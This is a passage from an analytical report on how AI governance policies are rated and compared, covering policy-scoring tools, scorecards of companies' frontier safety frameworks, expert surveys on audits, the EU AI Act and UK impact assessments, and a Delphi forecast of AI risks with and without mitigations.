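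The software cuts a policy into overlapping passages of 200 words. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software does the same with the definition of each rubric topic, compares every passage with every topic, and keeps the closest passage for each topic. This gives a score out of 100 on each attribute, which users see in a chart alongside the relevant excerpts. The EU AI Act, for example, scores 61 on safety and security and 53 on national security.

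The researchers checked this design by interviewing 24 experts for about half an hour each and surveying 16 people online, some of whom they had also interviewed. The experts commented on the definitions and topics and suggested influential policies for each area. Their comments led to several changes, such as renaming a vague "public interest" attribute "civil and human rights", but the experts found the numerical weights too abstract to criticize. The researchers set the weights themselves, based on how prominent each topic was in existing policies and what the interviewees had emphasized, so these are not swing weights. Incident reporting kept a 15% weight, although it was less prominent in the texts, because the interviewees strongly supported it.

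The researchers also ran the tool on 91 model policies that they had already sorted by attribute. In 73 cases the highest score fell on the expected attribute, but the same policies had helped to shape the rubrics, which weakens this evidence. The 20 policies in the safety group scored slightly higher on average for national security (54.7) than for safety and security (53.3). The researchers attribute this to real overlap, since protection against cyberattacks serves both goals. They then ran the tool on 883 other documents, most of which they had not used to build it. The tool sorted them in roughly the same proportions as two commercial language models did, except that the models differed on the boundary between safety and national security.

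These checks show that the tool can identify what a policy is about. They don't show that high-scoring policies work better, and the researchers don't claim that they do. The researchers also warn that the tool can't distinguish between provisions that promote, restrict or exempt something. A clause that exempts open models from safety testing could score about as highly on testing as one that requires it.

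The scores also depend on the scorer. On the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large online platforms, the tool gave 50 for antitrust and 39 for industrial policy. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, using the same rubrics, gave 100 and 2.5. The researchers think commercial models pick up only a law's headline subject. But they acknowledge that embedding models tend to push scores toward the middle of the scale, so some of the nuance in their own results may come from the method.

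Carvão and his colleagues deliberately do not name a winner. They argue that any ranking would depend on contestable choices of attributes and weights, and that people with different priorities may reasonably choose differently. They publish their weights and code so users can substitute their own. Another reason, from their interviewees, is that a policy's effects depend on funding, enforcement and years of implementation, which its text does not show. One interviewee wanted every rubric to include a line on enforcement. Another worried that long rubrics could encourage excessive intervention, because a bill that touches every topic scores well even if its provisions work against one another.

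The researchers are right not to rank policies, given what the tool measures. A legislator can use it to quickly see that one bill concentrates on the workforce and another on cybersecurity, but would have to predict separately what either bill would achieve.

### Scoring company safety frameworks

A scorecard can get closer to measuring quality by rating how specific a commitment is. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, derived the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and divided them into four equally weighted groups, covering how a company identifies risks, analyzes them, reduces them and governs its own decisions. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 50%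 on one it addresses moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% if nothing could reasonably be better.

Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

Wording strongly affects these results, because "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". Partly for this reason, Meta (21%) finished just ahead of Google DeepMind (20%), whose framework uses more discretionary language. AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, uses a broader range of evidence and gives DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Firm wording is useful because outsiders can't hold a company to a promise it never clearly made. But California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, so a cautious company might promise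 less. That would lower its score even if its conduct stayed the same or improved.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge other limitations. They scored whether a commitment is present, not the quality of the process behind it, so a company could earn a high score for defining dangerous capability thresholds even if it set them too high to catch anything. Some companies may do more than they disclose, and others may break their promises. SaferAI had also helped with the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The scores also go out of date quickly. Anthropic released a new version of its policy in February 2026, after the assessment had ended.

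The researchers suggest that closing the gap between 18% and 54% could make AI substantially safer, assuming that better frameworks go with lower risk. That assumption may well be correct, but the scores aren't evidence for it. Nobody knows how many percentage points of risk, if any, a company removes by raising its framework score ten points, so an analyst can't convert the scores into improvement scores.

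These ratings are more useful for describing the baseline. For instance, seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on involving internal auditors. An analyst considering an audit requirement can treat those seven companies as the most likely to change their behavior, and then check what they do in practice.

### Counting gaps in coverage

Other scorecards assess laws and company policies together to find risks that nobody has addressed. In a forum post, *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, Franklin (2026) scored 21 instruments against 29 risks. An instrument gets 0 for a risk it ignores, 1 for mentioning it, 2 for specific provisions and 3 for provisions backed by enforcement. The average score was 0.64. When Franklin grouped the risks into eight categories, 58% of the scores were 0 and 2% were 3. He notes that even a 3 reflects "intent as opposed to efficacy".

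The company frameworks outscored the EU AI Act on some of the risks that matter most for frontier AI. On alignment and control, the frameworks from Anthropic and Google DeepMind scored 2.3 and the Act scored 1.3. In an improvement score, though, the frameworks mostly belong in the baseline, because they would probably have existed without the Act. The Act's contribution is what it adds to them, including penalties and rules that a company can't repeal.

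Franklin also concludes that the least-covered categories, such as economic and social risks, offer policymakers "the highest marginal return on new governance investment". This doesn't follow from the scores, because the return on a new rule depends on how large the risk is, how well existing institutions already contain it, and whether the rule would work. A risk can score close to zero because general labor or competition law deals with it, or because nobody knows of a rule that would help. Franklin mentions that non-AI policies may cover some of these risks, but his matrix does not measure how much of them those policies cover.

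Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, draw more cautious conclusions from a similar exercise. They used a language model's classification of 684 federal documents to measure how often and how thoroughly each one covered 24 risks and 14 sectors of the economy. They then compared this coverage with vulnerability ratings from the 272 experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed.

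Their simplest measure converts the experts' vulnerability rating from a 1–5 scale to a number between 0 and 1, then subtracts the share of documents about a risk that also mention the sector. A sector that experts rate at 4 gets 0.75, so if 30% of the relevant documents mention it, the gap is 0.45. An improvement score uses a similar subtraction, but vulnerability and document share are not predicted outcomes and don't share a unit. Hung and colleagues therefore advise reading the results only as a relative ranking of sectors.

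Finance and health care received less coverage than one might expect from their vulnerability ratings. The researchers don't conclude that these sectors lack protection, because their source, an archive of AI policy documents, mostly leaves out general laws. Both sectors are already heavily regulated, so the gap may be small or nonexistent. The archive also includes proposals, so a bill with no chance of passing can add as much coverage as a law in force.

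A rating based on a policy's text can come closer to measuring its effect by considering whether anyone has the means to carry it out. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, propose criteria for comparing the policies of seven countries and the EU, including whether the responsible institutions are able to implement their commitments. They treat legal force separately from detail, because voluntary guidance can be more thorough than a law but carries no penalty. However, they say that their framework evaluates what policies provide on paper and does not estimate enforcement or outcomes.

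### Two surveys with opposite results on audits

Experts can consider things that a text leaves out, such as politics and the competence of regulators. Whether they do depends on the question they are asked.

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a study by RAND, a US research institute. The study used the Delphi method, an anonymous survey with several rounds, in which participants see one another's answers and may revise their own. Over three rounds in January and February 2025, 24 US experts in AI technology and policy assessed how far each of 11 categories of legal and policy measures could give developers incentives to make an AI catastrophe less likely.

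The experts rated the desirability and feasibility of most categories as uncertain, and grew more skeptical about feasibility over the rounds. They rated voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks as the most promising. They rated mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors as the least promising. They thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues therefore suggest concentrating on measures that states, companies and nongovernmental organizations can take without the federal government.

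An earlier survey had the opposite result. In 2024, Risto Uuk and colleagues asked 76 experts about 27 measures for reducing large-scale risks from general-purpose AI. The experts came from several fields, including AI safety, critical infrastructure, and biological and nuclear weapons. The researchers asked them to assume that the law required each measure, that developers carried it out well, and that competent authorities oversaw it.

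On that assumption, three measures stood out. Between 70% and 91% of the experts, depending on the type of risk, agreed that reporting safety incidents and sharing security information would be effective. The range was 70% to 86% for risk assessments before release and 62% to 87% for third-party audits before release. At least 91% considered every measure technically feasible.

Independent audits were near the top of one list, and mandatory audits were near the bottom of the other. The difference between the questions could produce this result even if every expert held the same beliefs, though the two panels may have disagreed.

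Suppose an expert believes that mandatory audits would cut the risk of catastrophe by 40% if a competent regulator supervised them, and that there is a 10% chance of getting such audits. She believes that incentives to disclose risks would cut the risk by 15%, and that there is a 60% chance of getting them. When Uuk and colleagues ask her which measure would be more effective, she chooses audits. When RAND asks which is more promising, she may multiply each effect by its chance and choose the incentives, because their expected cut is 9%, compared with 4% for audits. The figures are invented, but the pattern fits both surveys.

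The different questions probably don't fully explain the different results. RAND's experts also considered desirability, which can include costs and side effects, while Uuk and colleagues asked about technical feasibility, a much easier test than political feasibility. RAND's panel was entirely American and answered just as a new administration was revoking its predecessor's main executive order on AI, which may have affected the panel's view of mandatory rules. Skepticism may have increased between rounds because of those events, good arguments from other participants, or a drift toward the majority opinion. Only a survey that asked the same people both questions could separate these effects.

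### Which question suits which decision

A low chance of adoption should not reduce a measure's score if the score is meant to help legislators decide how to vote. Otherwise the reasoning would be circular. Experts would rate mandatory audits poorly because legislators are unlikely to pass them, and legislators would then reject the audits because of that rating.

An advocacy group choosing which bill to campaign for needs to know how much its campaign would raise each bill's chance of adoption. Campaigning for a bill that is certain to pass anyway is a poor use of its money, however good the bill.

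The quality of enforcement matters to both. Uuk and colleagues set it aside by asking their experts to assume good execution and competent oversight. This is a sensible way to estimate what a measure could achieve at best, but real regulators may lack staff, and auditors may depend on the companies that pay them. If the expert in the example expected real enforcement to deliver only a third of the benefit of mandatory audits, her estimate would fall from 40% to about 13%, below her figure for disclosure incentives.

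The share of experts who agree that a measure would reduce a risk also doesn't show how large the reduction would be. Suppose that 90% of a panel thinks one measure would reduce a risk by 1%, 60% thinks another would reduce it by 30%, and in each case the rest expect no effect. The average estimated reduction is 0.9% for the first measure and 18% for the second, but a survey that counts agreement would rank the first measure higher.

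Researchers can separate at least some of these questions. *Governing rapid technological change (2025)* reports a two-round Delphi study on the future of European AI governance. Participants rated how desirable and how probable developments were, and the two ratings often differed. Comparing them helps distinguish options that experts dislike from those they like but don't expect, but it doesn't give the size of any effect.

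None of these surveys defined a baseline for each measure, so the experts had to supply their own. One expert might have compared incident reporting with companies reporting nothing, and another with the information-sharing that already takes place. Their answers would differ even if they agreed about how well the measure works.

### The case for ratings

The strongest argument for absolute ratings is that they need no forecast. Forecasts about AI can quickly prove wrong. For example, a model reached one capability years before most participants in the biorisk study expected. An improvement score also combines several uncertain estimates, so it can look more precise than it is. If nobody can confidently predict a rule's effect, an accurate description of its contents may be more useful than a score based on guesses.

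Ratings also take little labor to produce in bulk. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how researchers there and at MIT compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. They then had the best-performing model classify more than 950 documents. The test was small, but teams of lawyers would have needed months to classify the documents by hand.

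Readers can check ratings in a way they can't check most predictions. Stelling and colleagues published a quotation and an explanation for each of their 780 scores, so anyone who disagrees with one can replace it and recalculate the total. They also keep their criteria fixed, which lets them detect when a company quietly weakens a commitment. Publishing the scores may put pressure on companies to improve, but it could also encourage them to improve only their documents.

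Low scores on specific provisions are usually more informative than high ones. A bill with no duty to report stolen models is unlikely to give a government earlier warning of thefts. A bill with that duty may give earlier warning, or may only require what companies already do. Ratings therefore work reasonably well for shortening a long list of options, as long as analysts don't discard a modest rule just because it looks weak next to stricter ones.

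Decision-makers who use ratings still have to make a prediction. A legislator who votes for the bill with the highest score is assuming that a better text will lead to a better outcome, and that the improvement will outweigh the bill's costs. An analyst who calculates an improvement score has to state that assumption and put a number on it, which makes it easier to challenge.

### Turning a rating into an improvement score

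Each rating already contains part of what an improvement score needs, but a different part is missing in each case.

| Rating | What a high score means | What an improvement score also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | The proposal is strict and has few exemptions | Costs, compliance by governments and companies, and the course of AI without the proposal |
| *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* | The text deals closely with a goal | Whether each clause requires or exempts something, and what it would change |
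| Stelling and colleagues | The company has made firm, detailed commitments | What the company does in practice, and how far each commitment lowers risk |
| Franklin | The instrument has enforceable provisions on many risks | The size of each risk, and the protection that other laws already provide |
| Romanosky and colleagues | Experts consider the measure desirable and feasible | Predicted risk with and without the measure, kept separate from its chance of adoption |
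| Uuk and colleagues | Experts agree that an ideal version would work | The size of the effect under realistic enforcement, and what would happen anyway |

A hypothetical audit requirement shows how much these additions can matter. Suppose a law would make all twelve companies in the framework study have internal auditors check their safety work, and that such audits cut a company's contribution to catastrophic risk by 20%. An analyst who assumed that every company complied fully, and that none already had audits, would conclude that the law removes 20% of the total risk.

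Suppose the seven companies that scored zero for internal audit really have no audits, and the other five have good ones. If five of the seven comply properly and all twelve companies contribute equally to the risk, the law removes 20% × 5/12, or about 8.3%, of the total risk. But the largest developers probably create most of the risk. If the five companies that already have audits account for 80% of it, and the other seven share the remaining 20% equally, the law removes 20% × 20% × 5/7, or about 2.9%. If two of the five companies that comply would have introduced audits anyway, the figure drops to 1.7%.

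The scorecard provided one input to this calculation, the number of frameworks that don't mention internal auditors. The analyst has to find the other inputs elsewhere: what companies do in practice, how much risk each contributes, how well they would comply, what they would do without the law, and how much an audit achieves. What an audit achieves is probably the hardest to estimate, and more detail about the wording of frameworks won't help.

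Surveys could supply some of these numbers with a fairly small change. Researchers could replace the question of whether audits are effective with two others: how likely is a specified harm by a specified date if the law doesn't pass, and how likely is it if the law passes and receives the enforcement the expert expects? The difference between the two answers, minus the cost of the law, would estimate the improvement.

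## Government impact assessments

Governments already make a comparison close to the one the surveys left out. When officials in the EU, the UK or the US propose a significant rule, they usually have to predict what would happen without it and compare several options with that prediction. They publish the result as an impact assessment. The European Commission published a detailed one in April 2021 with its proposal for the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence.

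### What the guidance requires

British officials follow the UK government's *Green Book* (2026), a manual for appraising public spending and regulation. They first explain why the government needs to act and what would happen if it didn't. They then draw up a long list of options, analyze a shortlist in detail and identify the option that offers the best value for money. Business as usual must be on the shortlist, even if it fails to meet objectives that every other option must meet.

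To describe business as usual, officials have to predict how people, companies and public bodies would pursue their aims under existing arrangements. They can then separate the effects of an intervention (additionality) from outcomes that would have happened anyway (deadweight). The UK government warns that overestimating the costs and risks of business as usual makes intervention look better than it is.

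Officials must also correct for optimism bias, appraisers' tendency to expect too much, by raising cost estimates and lowering benefit estimates. They calculate switching values, which show how far an assumption would have to change before an option stopped being worthwhile.

One difference from improvement scores is that, under the guidance, officials should usually present each option's costs and benefits in absolute terms rather than setting business as usual to zero. Readers can then see how bad the baseline is and still calculate each option's improvement over it. For example, a measure that removes 2 points of risk leaves 8 points if the baseline is 10, but only 1 if the baseline is 3.

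In an impact assessment, the Commission's officials describe a problem and how it would evolve, explain why the EU should act instead of national governments, and set objectives. They then compare options with a baseline, choose one and plan how to monitor it. They assessed the AI Act under guidelines from 2017. The Commission has since updated the accompanying toolbox, including in 2025.

Circular A-4 directs US federal agencies to explain the need for a rule, examine alternatives and evaluate benefits and costs. The 2003 version is back in force because the White House budget office rescinded its 2023 replacement in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. An older executive order requiring that a rule's benefits justify its costs also remains in effect, the Cato Institute notes in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*. But a 2025 order requires agencies to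 eliminate ten existing regulations for every new one, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (2026).

Under the ten-for-one requirement, an agency can tell whether to adopt a new rule only by assessing it together with the ten rules it would repeal. Suppose a new rule on reporting AI accidents has an improvement score of 5. If the ten old rules are useful and worth 0.7 points each, the package makes things worse by 2 points. If each is doing 0.3 points of harm, the package improves things by 8 points.

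### The baseline for the AI Act

In the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), the baseline is a future in which the EU passes no comprehensive law on AI. The EU would still revise its rules on machinery and product safety, adopt two laws on online platforms that were then in preparation, and encourage companies to follow voluntary codes.

Under the no-intervention baseline, the Commission expected more companies to adopt ethical principles, but it doubted that the public would trust unenforceable promises. Safety risks and violations of fundamental rights might grow as AI spread. After enough incidents, consumers might prefer companies with a good record, though this would favor large firms with well-known brands.

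It was also skeptical of market forecasts, which put the EU's AI market in 2025 at between €32 billion and €66 billion and assumed no public backlash. In March 2020, one forecaster had predicted that the facial recognition market would grow by 14.5% a year. By June, after claims that the technology was discriminatory, IBM had stopped selling it, and Amazon and Microsoft had suspended sales to the police.

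The Commission's baseline is a prediction that includes pending laws and voluntary action. But the Commission did not quantify the harm it expected, such as how many people would suffer discrimination or injury from AI in 2025 or 2030 if the EU did nothing, so it could say only that an option would reduce harm, not by how much.

### Five options and their scores

The Commission compared five options with the baseline:

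- A voluntary label would let developers certify that their systems met EU requirements.
- Sector rules would deal with particular uses of AI one at a time, as problems appeared.
- A high-risk law would set binding requirements for uses that threaten safety or fundamental rights.
- A high-risk law with codes would add voluntary codes of conduct for all other AI.
- A universal law would apply the binding requirements to every AI system.

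It rated how well each option achieved four objectives, and then rated each option's cost-effectiveness, coherence with other EU policy, and proportionality, which means not imposing more than the objectives require. In the table, 0 means no better than the baseline, + partially better, ++ better and +++ much better.

| Criterion | Voluntary label | Sector rules | High-risk law | High-risk law with codes | Universal law |
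|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and fundamental rights | 0 | + | ++ | ++ | +++ |
| Legal certainty | 0 | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Enforcement | 0 | + | ++ | ++ | +++ |
| Single European market | + | + | ++ | +++ | ++ |
| Cost-effective | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Coherent with EU policy | Partly | Partly | Fully | Fully | Fully |
| Proportionate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The Commission preferred the high-risk law with codes. It used plus signs as rough scores for improvement, but they don't refer to any particular date, and it neither weighted them nor added them up. Simply adding them would put the universal law first with ten, followed by the preferred option with nine and the plain high-risk law with eight.

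The Commission decided against the universal law because of its cost, which counted against it on three criteria. It judged the law not cost-effective because the extra expense would bring little extra trust, and disproportionate for much the same reason. It also rated the law lower for its effect on the single market, because higher costs could lead companies to offer fewer AI products. Combining these ratings in a weighted sum would double-count the cost.

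The decision may still have been right, since most of the additional systems would pose little risk. But the choice between the two options depends on this point, and the Commission argued it without estimating the risk.

The preferred option, which added voluntary codes for lower-risk AI to the high-risk law, scored one plus higher than the high-risk law alone because the codes might increase trust in that AI. The Commission reasoned that companies would join a code only if the benefits to them outweighed the costs. Under this reasoning, any voluntary measure would count as cost-effective, so the codes were unlikely to lower the option's score.

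### What compliance would cost

The cost estimates are the most numerical part of the assessment. The Commission took them from a support study, which estimated the hours that each requirement would take and multiplied them by a standard hourly wage. For an average system, which it assumed to cost €170,000 to develop, the figures were:

| Requirement | Cost | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Data quality | €2,763 | Developer |
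| Documentation and traceability | €4,390 | Developer |
| Information for users | €3,627 | Developer |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | Only developers that don't follow standard business practice |
| Human oversight | €7,764 a year | Users of the system, where they need it |

The first three come to about €10,800. The Commission then allowed for what companies would do anyway. It left out robustness and accuracy because it expected good developers to ensure that their products worked, and it assumed that ordinary practice would cover about a third of the remaining cost. That left €6,000 to €7,000 per system, which it put at roughly 4–5% of the development cost, though the figure is closer to 4%.

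DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%* reported a much larger figure from the same support study. All five costs in the table add up to €29,277, which is 17% of €170,000. The 17% and 4–5% figures therefore differ mostly because they use different baselines. The higher figure fits a developer that would otherwise do none of this work and whose customers would have nobody overseeing the system. It is right for some companies but overestimates what the law adds on average.

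To estimate the law's total cost, the Commission applied 4–5% to the highest forecast of EU investment in AI in 2025, about €65 billion. It estimated that a law covering all AI would cost roughly €3 billion, plus €1 billion to €3 billion for outside checks. It assumed that no more than 5–15% of systems would be high-risk, which reduced the €3 billion to between €100 million and €500 million, plus about €100 million for outside checks on some systems.

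These totals depend heavily on the share of high-risk systems, and lawmakers had not yet decided which uses to list. If a third of systems had qualified, the maximum compliance cost would have been about €1 billion. But the Commission regarded its figures as upper limits because it expected developers of sensitive products to take more care than average even without a law.

### Two baselines in one assessment

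The Commission calculated these costs against a future without national AI laws. Elsewhere, it predicted that national governments would pass such laws if the EU didn't act, and it counted preventing them as one of the main benefits of the Act. It acknowledged the mismatch and pointed out that companies might pay as much or more to comply with conflicting national laws. Its estimate therefore probably overstates the costs the Act added.

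An assessment can overstate the Act's benefits by mixing two baselines. Suppose the Act would prevent 100 harms a year, and national laws would have prevented 40 of them. Compared with a Europe that has no AI laws, the Act would prevent 100 harms. Compared with a Europe of national laws, it would prevent 60 harms and spare companies from having to comply with different rules in each country. Crediting the Act with both preventing all 100 harms and simplifying the rules would be a mistake, because the national laws that would have complicated business would also have prevented 40 of the harms.

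The Commission came close to making this mistake in its scores. For the safety objective, it assumed that the risks of AI would go unaddressed under the baseline, but for the single market objective, it expected national governments to address them.

The largest benefit figure in the discussion of costs also uses the second baseline. In a footnote, the European Commission cites an estimate that a common EU framework on AI ethics could add €294.9 billion to GDP by 2030, compared with fragmented national action. Subtracting the compliance costs from that figure would mix two different comparisons.

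### What lawmakers changed afterward

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 with rules that none of the five options contained. Developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, must document them. Developers of the most capable models must also test them, assess and reduce risks to society as a whole, and report serious incidents. These rules contain most of the Act's requirements for frontier developers.

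The 2021 assessment can't show what these rules achieve. It compared options for regulating uses of AI, such as recruitment software, and was based on a typical system that cost €170,000 to develop. Frontier models cost hundreds of times as much. A new assessment would need a baseline that accounts for the frontier companies' own safety testing, which barely existed in 2021. Lawmakers also required some users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights, a kind of duty the Commission had considered and discarded.

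Assessments made before a law passes have a general weakness, because legislators can rewrite what officials proposed and assessed. An assessment is a good guide to the final law only where the law still matches the proposal.

An amendment to a law should be compared with the law as already adopted. In late 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Because the EU had already adopted the Act, the baseline for that proposal is the Act taking effect on its original dates. On the 2021 figures, a year's delay would save companies at most about €600 million and leave the public without those protections for a year. An analysis that kept the 2021 baseline of no AI law would show the delayed Act as a gain and omit the year of lost protection.

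American frontier AI laws have come from state legislatures. Circular A-4 applies to federal agencies, so it did not require a cost-benefit comparison for California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. If a federal agency later wrote rules covering the same companies, its baseline would have to include both state laws.

### The UK's assessments

The UK government's 2023 *UK AI Regulation Impact Assessment* includes an "Option 0", described as both "do nothing" and the counterfactual, and a "do minimum" option in which existing regulators would follow advisory principles without any new legal duty. The difference between these two options is likely to be small and hard to measure, because UK regulators already had powers over medicine, finance and other fields where companies use AI, and many would presumably have applied them to AI without the principles.

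The government commissioned research on costs from the consultancy Frontier Economics. *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* estimates that creating a central AI regulator could cost the UK £3 billion more in lost AI revenue between 2023 and 2032 than adapting the rules in each sector.

That figure ranks two measures on revenue, but without a baseline it doesn't show whether either is better than doing nothing. A central regulator could also cost more revenue because it stopped more harmful products.

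Frontier Economics also tried to go beyond measuring compliance costs, which it considers an important first step but too narrow. Regulation can raise consumer prices, burden small companies disproportionately or remove banned systems from the market, but can also increase trust. Including these effects makes a forecast more complete, but also more dependent on assumptions about how much trust would rise.

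The UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence impact assessment*, published in March 2026, deals with whether developers may train models on copyrighted work. The government had consulted on four options, including doing nothing. Officials did not estimate the costs or benefits in money because the evidence and the international context were changing so quickly. Omitting the figures is more honest than giving a precise guess, but it leaves ministers to weigh the options without knowing even roughly how large the effects are.

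### Disputes over the method

Broughel, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *Rules for Robots* (2023) that proposals to regulate AI often lack evidence both that a problem exists and that the remedy would work. He calls this "Ready! Fire! Aim!" rulemaking, a phrase he takes from a former head of the US Environmental Protection Agency.

He also expects better outcomes without a new law than the Commission does. In his view, companies often have strong incentives to fix problems that threaten their finances or reputations, and many AI risks arise in fields that governments already regulate. Against that baseline, a new law would add much less. The Commission expected voluntary principles to fail because nobody could enforce them. Neither side estimates how often companies would fix such problems without a law, although the value of the law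 depends on it.

The clearest gap in the AI Act assessment is its lack of benefit figures. The Commission argues that the EU can act on more than economic grounds. Its guidelines allow intervention to protect fundamental rights, because even an efficient economy can produce unacceptable outcomes. The Commission gives the example of recruitment software that would be unprofitable if its developer had to stop it from discriminating against women. It accepts the lost business if the law drives that product off the market.

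This is a fair reason not to put a price on discrimination, but it doesn't explain why the Commission couldn't estimate how much discrimination each option would prevent. Sector rules would have protected some of the same people, and a rough count would have helped show what the broader law added.

The choice of options is also open to criticism. The high-risk law, the version with codes and the universal law would all impose the same requirements, but on different sets of systems, so the scores can't show whether any single requirement, such as human oversight, is worth its cost. The Commission had set out these requirements in a 2020 policy paper, before it published the comparison.

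It also gave the voluntary label a 0 for safety, although it acknowledged that the label might become so widespread that every company would have to meet its standard. An expected-value score would have included some credit for that possibility.

In its defense, the Commission could point to two years of preparation. It had derived the requirements from ethics guidelines, and more than 350 organizations had piloted a checklist based on those guidelines. More than 1,250 stakeholders had commented on the policy paper. The Commission also listed alternatives, such as independent checks on every high-risk system or on none, but it had rejected them before the scoring, so they don't appear in the comparison.

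The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's assessments, gave the draft a positive opinion on its second review. In EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service gave 143 Commission assessments from 2019 to 2024 an average score of 3.5, which it calls satisfactory. The average for 2020 and 2021, when this assessment was prepared, was 3.3.

For frontier AI, the most serious omission is catastrophic risk. The Commission's criteria do not include the probability of a disaster, and a calculation based on compliance costs and typical systems would not capture it. Broughel accepts that regulators should evaluate existential risks carefully, but says they should prioritize these risks only when the danger has been shown to be large enough. He also warns against "Pascal's mugging", an argument in which a tiny probability of an enormous loss outweighs everything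 else.

An impact assessment can include catastrophe without first settling its probability by calculating a switching value, here the reduction in risk at which a rule's benefits equal its costs. If a rule for frontier developers costs €600 million a year and a catastrophe would cost €1 trillion, the rule breaks even when it lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe by 0.06 percentage points, for example from 0.30% to 0.24%. If the catastrophe would cost €10 trillion, the threshold falls to 0.006 points.

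Officials could publish that threshold beside their cost estimates, and legislators could ask whether the rule is likely to reach it. A smaller threshold is easier to reach, but it is harder to check whether a rule reaches it, because few people can reliably tell a reduction of 0.006 points from no reduction.

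## Expert forecasts of risk with and without a measure

Impact assessments of AI rules have mostly not estimated how much a rule would lower the chance of a disaster, which is the number that matters most for frontier models. Forecasting studies try to estimate it directly by asking people how likely a disaster is with and without certain measures. Each answer is a conditional forecast, the probability of an outcome given that a stated event or policy occurs. Whether the difference between two such answers counts as an improvement score depends on how the researchers worded the question and what the forecasters imagined.

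### A Delphi study of 24 risks

The largest study of this kind is the 2026 Delphi by Saeri and colleagues, who surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries online in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

The 24 risks range from fraud and loss of privacy to AI-enabled weapons, and each expert rated only the risks within their expertise. For each risk, the expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that it might cause in the five years to late 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to democracy, rights or privacy.

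The experts did this for a business-as-usual path and for a "pragmatic mitigations" path, in which organizations and governments make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address AI risks.

Under business as usual, the panel's average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations, it stayed above 10% for five risks: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), power centralization (11%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). It did not fall below 5% for any risk.

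The drop from 18 risks to five depends on the 10% cutoff, which Saeri and colleagues describe as a reference level for comparing risks, not an objective threshold. With a cutoff of 11.5%, only three risks would have remained above it. AI misalignment, in which a system pursues goals that conflict with those of people, finished at 9%, just below the 10% cutoff. The size of each risk's fall is therefore more informative than the count.

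### Ranking by level and by fall

The table gives the business-as-usual and mitigated forecasts for seven of the risks. Most figures come from Saeri and colleagues, but the business-as-usual figure for environmental harm and the mitigated figure for false information come from PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* (2026), a trade-press account of the study. The last column is calculated from the others and is approximate.

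| Risk | Experts in this area | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with mitigations | Fall (points) | Share of risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% | 10 | 45% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% | 9 | 45% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 18.0% | 11% | 7 | 40% |
| Environmental harm | 34 | 17% | 12% | 5 | 30% |
| AI misalignment | 125 | 17% | 9% | 8 | 45% |
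| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 7% | 10 | 60% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 7% | 6 | 45% |

The order of the risks depends on whether they are ranked by business-as-usual level or by expected fall. Competitive dynamics, meaning races between companies or states that lead them to release unsafe systems, ranks sixth of the seven by level but joint first by fall. Environmental harm ranks joint fourth by level and last by fall. A government that prioritized the highest risks would put environmental harm slightly ahead of competitive dynamics, while one that prioritized the largest expected improvements would put competitive dynamics far ahead.

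Saeri and colleagues offer three possible reasons why the high risks fell furthest. Experts may think these risks are easier to reduce, companies and governments may already have started to reduce them, or a high number may have more room to fall. The last column of the table fits the third explanation. Five of the seven risks lose between 40% and 45% of their level, so for those five the ranking by fall largely repeats the ranking by level. Only competitive dynamics and environmental harm clearly depart from this pattern, and the evidence for environmental harm is thin because only 34 experts claimed relevant knowledge.

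The ranking of risks also depends on the scale. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Priority Risk View*, an interactive chart of the study's results, ranks risks by how much mitigations lower their average severity, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The reductions are similar across the 24 risks, between 0.36 and 0.53 points. But the scale treats every step as equal, although the steps represent very different losses. Under the study's financial thresholds, shifting one percentage point of probability from catastrophic to severe reduces expected losses by at least $900 million, while shifting it from minor to negligible reduces them by at most $10,000. Both shifts lower average severity by 0.01. An improvement score would need to give much more weight to the steps near the catastrophic end of the scale, and the ranking would then depend mostly on that end.

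### Limits of the Delphi's percentages

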